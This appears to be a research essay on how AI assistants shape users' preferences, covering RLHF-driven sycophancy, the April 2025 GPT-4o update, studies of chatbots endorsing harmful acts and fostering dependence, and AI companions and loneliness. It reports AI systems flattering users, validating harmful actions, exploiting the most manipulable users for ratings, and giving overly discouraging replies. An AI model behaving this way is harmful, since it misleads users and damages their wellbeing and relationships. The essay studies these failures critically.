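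Someone who believes in objective value can also describe a change of values as a change of belief about what is valuable. People should normally take account now of what they expect to learn. Someone who is certain that tomorrow they will be 70 per cent confident of rain on Saturday should be 70 per cent confident today. If Fernando expects old age to teach him that his children have the better claim, he should already think so. If he expects old age merely to cloud his judgement, he needn't adopt that view now, just as someone who has taken magic mushrooms needn't defer to the beliefs they will have in an hour. The academic can't treat both of his possible changes as discoveries, since Oxford and Sweden can't each be better than the other. Pettigrew rejects this approach because it requires an implausibly strong belief in one correct set of values.

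Objective goods help explain what is wrong with some contented lives. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A theory that counts only satisfied wants implies that the fox loses nothing by going without. But he thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Elster calls wants that shrink to fit what is available *adaptive preferences*.

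An AI adviser could change a user's preferences without arguing for anything. If it never showed her any jobs abroad, she might stop wanting one and then report that she was happy with its suggestions. But people also adapt sensibly, as when an injured runner takes up swimming and comes to love it. Her love of swimming isn't suspect merely because it began with a loss. It would be more worrying if she had come to love it because an app had hidden a treatment that would let her run again.

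### Two philosophers and one scheduler

*Humans are not agents*, a short post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a case in which the adviser has even more control. A person has a long-term preference not to live past a hundred, but every year they will have a short-term preference to live until the next. Together, these short-term preferences amount to wanting to live forever.

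Armstrong argues that people often have no settled view about which preference they want to prevail, and that the way someone frames the question can decide their answer. He imagines an AI system that schedules a person's meetings and must choose which of two philosophers they meet first, because meeting neither isn't an option. Professor R. T. Long will persuade them to follow their long-term preferences, and Paul Kurtz their short-term ones. Whoever they meet first will convince them for good.

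Telling the scheduler to respect the person's meta-preferences doesn't help it choose a meeting, because the person has no meta-preference until after the meeting, and will then approve of whichever meeting the scheduler arranged. Counting present preferences doesn't help either, since the person now has both, and a weighted average would need the weights that the philosophers are about to supply.

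Meta-preferences can guide a choice when they exist before it. Pettigrew's Giang values only seriousness but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity, and spending time with a light-hearted friend would change him in the way he already wants. But Pettigrew sees no general reason to put such wishes first. Someone who enjoys reality television and wishes they preferred Handel could resolve the conflict by giving up the wish. The wish might also change along with the taste, and appeals to further wishes about wishes could go on indefinitely. In a review of the book, Strohmaier (2021) suggests that readers may feel the subject deserves more than the three pages Pettigrew gives it.

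A real assistant could often present both philosophers' arguments together, which would be fairer than choosing one. It would still have to decide which argument to put first and how to word the question, and those details might determine which argument persuades a person with no settled view.

### Standards for the role of an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are useful evidence but the wrong target. They argue that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, much as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose starting from the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what its user values. When a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision rather than pretending to know which option is better or trying to optimise their life. It lets their values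 change through exploration and reflection, and doesn't manipulate them.

This suits the academic well. The assistant could describe both careers, warn him that he will probably come to prefer whichever he chooses, and leave the decision to him. It no longer needs to work out which of his possible selves is right. The scheduler's case is harder, because every available action will shape the person's values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want values to change only in "normatively acceptable" ways, but acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to tell which changes are legitimate.

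Somebody must therefore decide what counts as acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards, and they expect people to agree more easily on a few principles than on how to rank every outcome. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up the idea and calls for fair deliberation about the standards for each role. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) notes that social science can clarify which norms a designer is using and whom they are meant for, but can't determine which norms should govern a system.

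Julia Li (2026) warns in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that negotiation could also deepen existing inequalities, because its quality may depend on the institutions a community already has for such discussions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that common training methods fix their target when developers collect the data, so lock-in is a risk here too.

Where negotiators can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the standards people would hypothetically agree to, or letting each party run its own system if the effects on others are small. A choice between two careers mostly affects the person making it, so perhaps users should pick the assistant they like, though someone who picks one at twenty-five is also picking it for the person they will be at fifty. Some users might want an assistant that acts on today's wishes, and others one that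 reminds them of their long-term plans. Either could be recognised as a good assistant, but in Armstrong's example the two would send the same person to different philosophers.

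## Chatbots trained on immediate approval

Developers have written standards for how an assistant should behave, and the Model Spec, from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, explicitly discourages flattering users. But developers also train chatbots on what people like, and people tend to like being agreed with. This can lead to *sycophancy*, which Anderson and colleagues define as unjustified agreement or endorsement, such as backing a plan that could do harm. Sympathy isn't sycophancy on this definition, because a chatbot can comfort someone without telling them they were right.

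### How a rating rewards agreement

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he shouted at his sister over lunch, and asks whether he was wrong. The chatbot could comfort him by calling his anger understandable. It could then endorse the shouting by telling him he was right to stand up for himself, or it could say that the shouting probably hurt her and suggest that he ring her.

Say that 60 in 100 RLHF raters, choosing soon after they read the two replies, prefer the first. (The numbers here are invented, but the formulas are standard.) A reward model usually turns such comparisons into scores, r₁ and r₂, by assuming that

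P(first reply preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))),

so a 60 per cent preference gives a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training towards higher scores usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of that penalty and training finds the best trade-off, it multiplies the odds of the first reply over the second by

e^((r₁ − r₂)/β) = 1.5^(1/β).

With β at 0.1, that is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that used to give the two replies equally often would now give the endorsing one about 98 per cent of the time, even though 40 in 100 raters preferred the other.

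The data don't include anything that happens after the rating. The man may apologise, or he and his sister may not speak for a year, but the developer has only a transcript and a rating made before either could happen. If he comes back to complain that she isn't answering his calls, that conversation gets its own rating, and the chatbot can score well again by blaming her. Collecting more ratings doesn't help if they are all made in the first few minutes, because they don't record what happens over the following week.

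The weakness of the final-reward objective also appears when the man does the rating himself, because he approves of replies that persuade him he was right. Commercial incentives add to the problem. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward companies for longer use, even when a user would be better off using the chatbot less.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

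OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained about its flattery, and some replies were worse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

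OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the shift worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so it isn't clear how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

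Before the release, the model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went ahead because of the users' positive response. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, the same signal it had just added to training, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up through flattery would have looked like an improvement.

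The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

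OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if user trials looked good. It also planned to let users opt in to an early trial and give direct feedback. These changes might catch another sycophantic model before release, but they don't remove thumbs ratings from training or track what happens to users after they take the model's advice.

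### Advice about quarrels

OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but milder sycophancy was common across the industry. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Given statements about potentially harmful acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document, the models endorsed the act in 47 per cent of the replies that took a clear side.

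The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had judged all the writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. Random answers would give about the same result, so this figure alone isn't enough to tell flattery from poor moral judgement.

The comparison with human advice is better evidence, though it depends on which humans give the advice. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a critic, accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. The researchers used strangers with no stake in the dispute as their baseline, and don't know whether close friends would have agreed with the writers more or less often.

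Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then measured how such replies affect readers. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot randomly assigned to take their side or oppose them. Afterwards, everyone rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows how far ratings after supportive replies differed from ratings after critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

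| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, but a single conversation still produced them. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received critical replies from the chatbot, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received supportive ones.

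Ratings collected at that point would have rewarded the supportive replies. Participants rated them 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more, and in the live chats were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. They often called it "objective" or "fair", perhaps partly because chatbots rarely say outright that the user is right. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model called this unconventional but said it seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

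People who believed the reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed it came from a person, but it influenced both groups about equally.

None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot. In the live chats, one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of the difference may therefore come from people giving in to an unfairly harsh critic. Some of them may have been in the right, in which case an apology wouldn't necessarily be a better outcome. The researchers also measured only intentions, shortly after the chat, and "dependence" in the title refers largely to people saying they would come back. They did not later check whether anyone did, or whether any relationship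 suffered.

### Advice that people follow

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in the UK for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o and surveyed them again two to three weeks later. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. About 95 per cent completed the second survey.

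By then, 75.6 per cent of those who had asked for personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5 per cent in the control group, where the chatbot had also made suggestions. People were not noticeably more cautious when more was at stake, and more than 60 per cent followed even high-stakes advice. Yet at the second survey, the wellbeing of those who had asked for personal advice was no better than that of people who had chatted about their hobbies.

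Immediately after the conversation, the advice group felt slightly worse than the hobby group, presumably because discussing a problem is less pleasant than discussing a hobby. The difference had disappeared by the second survey. Training a chatbot on users' mood at the end of a chat would therefore teach it to steer them away from their problems, with no lasting benefit to them.

People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but the same was true of people who followed suggestions about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make a change both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is. Giving the chatbot personal information about users raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. It also improved wellbeing slightly at the second survey, but only to the level of the control group.

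These results don't show that advice from a chatbot is useless. Everyone in the trial talked to one, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. Three weeks is also too short to judge a change of career, and a general wellbeing score may not reflect the benefit of settling one argument. The researchers also filtered out harmful replies, although this affected fewer than one message in a thousand. The results provide little evidence about people who confide in a chatbot every night for months.

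The figure of three-quarters relies on what people said they had done. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026) reports an experiment that measured a choice involving money. Participants decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won £97 in a lottery. They preferred the AI's advice to a human's, even though neither made a measurable difference to how much they chose to give. The chatbot was not instructed to argue for giving more or less, so its advice may not have pushed people consistently in one direction.

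### Conversations that go wrong

Experiments with volunteers can easily miss rare harms. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is made by Anthropic, where the first two authors work. The researchers used a language model to classify the conversations by *disempowerment potential*, the risk that the chatbot will distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over decisions that ought to reflect the user's own values.

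In some conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives or intelligence services were conspiring against them. In others, it called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. Some users had it write their romantic messages word for word, over 50 or more exchanges, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending each one.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. When beliefs were at risk, it was usually because Claude agreed with something the user already thought, and seldom because it invented falsehoods.

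To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average where there were signs that users had already acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't really theirs. Users in these conversations often expressed regret. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then told it things like "it wasn't me". But users who had come to believe something false still gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average, presumably because they hadn't realised it was false.

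These were different conversations, so they don't prove that the same person would come to regret a conversation they first approved of. The people who choose to leave ratings may also be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if people rate a conversation by what they know at the time. It also suggests that asking for ratings later would help when someone regrets sending a message, but much less when they still hold a false belief.

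Ratings like these needn't make a model worse if other parts of its training counteract them. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now also train on examples generated from written standards, although human feedback remains central. They tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. A language model wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each one 32 times. The answers the reward model chose were disempowering about as often as the answers overall, so it neither increased nor reduced the problem much.

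An average rating can also hide harm to a minority. In earlier experiments with simulated users, training on user feedback taught a chatbot to identify and exploit the users who were easiest to manipulate, while it behaved acceptably towards everyone else. Such a model could have excellent ratings overall. In the Claude sample, about 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of a mental health crisis, and disempowerment potential was more common among vulnerable users.

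### Where immediate ratings work

Someone who asks for code can usually run it straight away, so an immediate rating reflects whether it works. Anderson and colleagues agree that preference training does well when users can judge success at once, as they can with code or instruction-following. These tasks are a large part of what chatbots do, and software development alone made up about 40 per cent of the Claude conversations. Anderson and colleagues also count clear explanations among these tasks, which is more doubtful. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that people who use AI to make up for a skill they lack can gain a false sense of competence, so a student may rate an explanation highly and still fail the exam.

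Comfort also has value in itself. Denton and colleagues report that talking to an empathetic chatbot may calm people who are prone to anxiety or depression, and that practising a difficult conversation with a chatbot can make people more confident in the real one. Someone whose mother has just died probably doesn't need a chatbot to challenge their reasoning. A chatbot that withheld comfort would deprive people of a certain benefit for the sake of an unproven long-term one.

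Anderson and colleagues observe that people complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and complained again when it turned cold. It is hard to tell from the later complaints whether people missed the warmth or the agreement.

In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, some participants read replies in the style of a close friend, and others read replies with the same content in a neutral, machine-like style. The style made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that a chatbot could stay friendly while telling people they were wrong. It would probably still get lower ratings than a friendly chatbot that agreed with them, so training on those ratings would push it towards agreement.

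### Sycophancy in recent models

Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 9 per cent of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). The figure was 25 per cent for conversations about relationships and 38 per cent for those about spirituality, where answers are hard to check. An automatic classifier judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. Cheng and colleagues instead counted endorsements of users' actions, so we can't compare the two sets of figures to judge whether models have improved.

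Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a technical report on the model's abilities and safety, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6 but also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have missed this increase. Both kinds of test assess what the chatbot writes, so a model could do well on them and still give advice that turns out badly.

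## AI companions and loneliness over weeks and months

An *AI companion* is a chatbot that somebody treats as a friend, partner or confidant. Apps such as Replika and Character.AI specialise in this, but people can also use general-purpose chatbots this way. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of them had used a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT.

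Researchers have measured the effects of using AI companions after a single chat, after several weeks and over a year. Companions look much better in the single-chat studies than in the longer ones.

### Relief after one conversation

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people how lonely they felt before and after a session with an AI companion, and found that the session reduced their loneliness. People who answer the same question before and after a chat may guess what the researchers hope to find, so another experiment measured loneliness only afterwards, and found the effect again. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes the relief as on a par with that from human interaction.

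The researchers also compared a companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a chatbot that could do only basic tasks. Feeling heard helped explain users' relief. The longest of these experiments lasted seven days, so they can't show the effects of using a companion for months.

A later trial conflicts with the earlier comparison between chatbots and human company. It randomly assigned university students to interact with a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student, or to write in a journal. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that loneliness fell most among those who interacted with another student, and that the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did. The results may differ because this trial measured loneliness over time, while the earlier comparison measured relief straight after a chat.

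### Four weeks of conversations

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI describe a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. They randomly varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether their conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

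People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results on all these measures. This is a correlation, because the researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and not the amount of use. Loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether having one was better or worse than having none.

Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking, which includes joking, simulating emotion, claiming to have experiences and gradually disclosing more about itself. They then added this direction to the model's activity, multiplied by a number λ between −1 and +1. The model ranged from cold and formal at −1 to intensely friendly at +1.

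The 2,028 adults each talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

Kirk and colleagues tested whether *liking*, the pleasure people take in something, would diverge from *wanting*, their desire to continue with it. This happens in addiction, when people keep seeking a drug they enjoy less and less. The researchers measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot. Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended.

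In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and warmed to the relationship-avoiding ones. Sadness at the end of conversations rose in every group, by about 2 points a week on average, and rose faster with relationship-seeking versions. People who had used those versions were also about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future.

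So liking and wanting diverged on average, though the shifts were small. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so the rise may partly be a reaction to the study ending.

Individual results varied more. Liking and wanting rose together in 45 per cent of people and fell together in 18 per cent. Another 14 per cent liked the chatbot more without wanting it more, and 23 per cent wanted it more while liking it less. Ratings fluctuate, so some people would fall into that last group by chance. The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. When the conversations were also personal, the figure was one in 11.

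Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection (0.04). People felt slightly better straight after talking to one, but this benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. They were no worse off than people in the second trial, while those who discussed policy had improved relative to that trial. Kirk and colleagues suggest that personal conversations may be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. But they didn't randomly assign people between the trials, so this comparison is weaker than those within the main trial.

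Developers usually train models on ratings collected after single conversations, when a friendly manner is most appealing. Ratings collected a month later would reward friendliness less, but they would still favour the relationship-seeking versions, which people found more engaging even in the twentieth session. A developer would need to measure attachment and health separately to detect the effects on them.

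Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at a moderate λ of about 0.5, and people found the most intense version less appealing. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 had a λ of about 0.28, so current models may be moving towards the level at which people become most attached.

### When talking to people seems like more work

AI companions could also change what people expect of one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that neither agreed nor disagreed. The earlier experiments on quarrels did not include this comparison.

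In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with one of the chatbots, then imagined discussing it with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (by 0.18 standard deviations) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough (0.26). The researchers measured these responses after a single session and did not check how any later conversation went.

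The longer trial lasted three weeks. Its 1,364 participants either had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or had none. At the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though both groups spent about as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues link the lower satisfaction to how people seemed to compare the AI with other humans. People who used the neutral chatbot felt more understood by other humans than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points for those who used the sycophantic one.

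The effect on satisfaction, which the researchers had planned as an exploratory measure, was small. They had chosen topics where agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so everyday chats might have less effect. The study lasted three weeks, which is too short to show whether people eventually stop calling their friends.

Offering a choice of chatbot may not prevent the problem. Another 500 people had brief conversations with all three kinds, and 55 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

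### A year of surveys

Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). People who increased their use of chatbots for company tended to report more emotional isolation four months later. People who felt isolated also tended to increase their use afterwards, so isolation and chatbot use could reinforce each other.

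The result depends on the measure of loneliness. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

Unlike a single survey, repeated surveys show which change came first, but they don't show that one caused the other. For example, someone whose marriage is ending might turn to a chatbot in spring and feel isolated by summer because of the divorce.

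In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. Only 12 per cent gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51 per cent described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Asking people why they use an app can therefore miss many who see their chatbot as a companion.

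People who named companionship as their main reason for using the app had wellbeing 0.48 lower on the study's standardised scale. The association was stronger among those who used the app more intensively (−0.31) and those who disclosed more about themselves (−0.38). Confiding in other people usually builds closeness, but here it went with lower wellbeing, perhaps because a chatbot offers no real reciprocity or because people in distress have more to confide.

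The study can't distinguish these explanations because it measured everyone only once. Stanford HAI's news report on the study's publication in *Nature Human Behaviour* is headlined *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which suggests a cause that the data can't establish. More intensive use of the app overall was associated with higher wellbeing, so the findings don't suggest that all heavy use is bad. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a longitudinal study by some of the same researchers, found that sustained companionship with AI predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. This fits the idea that companions displace human contact, although it is also a correlation.

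### Two weeks without AI assistants

A more direct test is to take AI away from people who already use it, as earlier experiments did with Facebook. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

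Productivity was the most frequent use for 84 per cent of these people, and only 3 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection, so they weren't mainly looking for company. The table shows how the 14-day group's results differed from the one-day group's, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
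| Loneliness during the study | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | Yes |
| Daily social interactions | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | Not on average, but the gap grew significantly |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the study | −0.16 | Yes |

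A difference of 0.10 is small and would move someone of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. Mood and broader psychological wellbeing did not change significantly, either during the study or two weeks later. A developer who tracked only users' mood would have seen no reason to worry about the effect on their social lives.

About 8 per cent of those who gave up AI for the fortnight described turning to people instead, such as by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues, and 19 per cent described seeking more interaction generally. But 42 per cent noticed little or no change in their social lives, and 9 per cent thought their social lives had become worse or gave a mixed account. An exploratory analysis suggested that more socialising after one week partly explained the lower loneliness at the end. The researchers had not randomised socialising, so lonely people's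 circumstances might explain some of that link.

People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break, while how long they used it each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. If so, the effect would be hard to detect by giving chatbots to new users for a month.

The follow-up figure is larger than the one for the study period, but this doesn't show that the benefit grew, because only about 440 people answered the follow-up and the researchers calculated the two figures with different models. After the study, the 14-day group said they were using AI less than the one-day group, although ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference. The 14-day group also reported a greater sense of competence and autonomy (both +0.18), though neither had differed significantly between the groups at the end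 of the fortnight.

Participants knew they had given up AI, and the 14-day group earned an $80 bonus for doing so, compared with $5.71 for the others. Some may have reported benefits they thought the researchers expected, but if that explained the results, their reported mood would probably have improved too. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the 14-day group, but an analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. The researchers planned the sample to detect effects of 0.3 or more, so their estimates of much smaller effects are imprecise.

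Everyone in the study was also willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who rely on a companion every night might refuse, so we can learn little from the experiment about what would happen if they lost it. But it suggests that an assistant can reduce contact with other people even when nobody treats it as a friend. A newcomer needs dozens of hours with an acquaintance to make a friend, and small requests for help may be one of the easiest ways to get some of that time.

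These results seem to conflict with the three-week sycophancy trial, where people spent no less time with others. Both could be right, because the trial compared one chatbot with another, while the deactivation experiment compared having AI assistants with having almost none.

### A simulation in which comfort does harm

*Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, by Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, simulates an AI companion and a lonely user. The user's loneliness drifts over time, and repeated short-term comfort adds to a second variable for accumulated harm. The paper compares an agent trained on engagement with one trained on long-term wellbeing. The first learned to give immediate relief without improving the user's underlying state.

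A simpler model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a comforting chat lowers a man's loneliness by 3 points that evening but raises it by 0.1 points on every later evening. If he has a chat every evening, his loneliness after the chat on evening k differs from what it would have been without the app by

0.1(k − 1) − 3.

He is less lonely at first, no better or worse off on evening 31, and lonelier from then on, even just after a chat. But each chat lowers his loneliness by 3 points, so researchers who asked him how lonely he felt before and after the chat on evening 60 would find the same benefit as on the first evening. Skipping a chat would make him feel worse that night, which would give him a reason to return.

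An agent that earns a point for every conversation is not penalised for the harm. Training an agent to minimise his total loneliness does penalise it, but only for harm within its horizon. With a horizon of 30 evenings, it would comfort him every time, because even the first chat adds only 29 × 0.1 = 2.9 points of later loneliness. With a horizon of a year, it would withhold comfort for about the first eleven months. That would be strange behaviour for a companion, and a better one would need to offer something else, such as help with contacting a friend.

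These results depend on the assumption that comfort does lasting harm. If each chat instead lowered loneliness on later evenings by 0.1 points, perhaps by giving the man confidence to see people, both agents would comfort him every night. Adorno and colleagues also assume that repeated comfort adds harm. Their simulation shows how an engagement objective could fail under that assumption, but it isn't evidence for the assumption. Only studies of people can show how large the lasting effect is and whether it is harmful.

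### Who seems to benefit

The lasting effect may differ between people. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that, in a sample from Guangzhou, using AI for companionship was associated with lower loneliness, especially among people with few human connections. Among these AI users, though, greater emotional dependence was associated with higher loneliness.

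*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes two small studies with encouraging results. Among 291 older people living alone, frequent users of a smart speaker were less lonely after two months. In a 12-week study of 50 older people who lived alone with chronic pain, loneliness fell significantly in a group that followed an enhanced routine with a voice assistant. Both groups in that study used an assistant twice a day, so the study can't show how participants would have fared without one.

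Researchers disagree about whether isolated people benefit most from AI companions. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that companions can improve long-term wellbeing for people with moderate social networks, while the Guangzhou study suggests that people with weaker networks benefit most. Among the Character.AI users, people with smaller networks were more likely to seek companionship from the app, but Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that this weakened the link between a small network and low wellbeing.

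Age and the kind of app might explain some of this. Of the Character.AI sessions that users shared, 68 per cent included romantic or intimate role-play, and a pensioner asking a smart speaker for company is probably doing something quite different. But the Guangzhou and Character.AI studies each measured people only once, so neither can show who would benefit from starting to use a companion.

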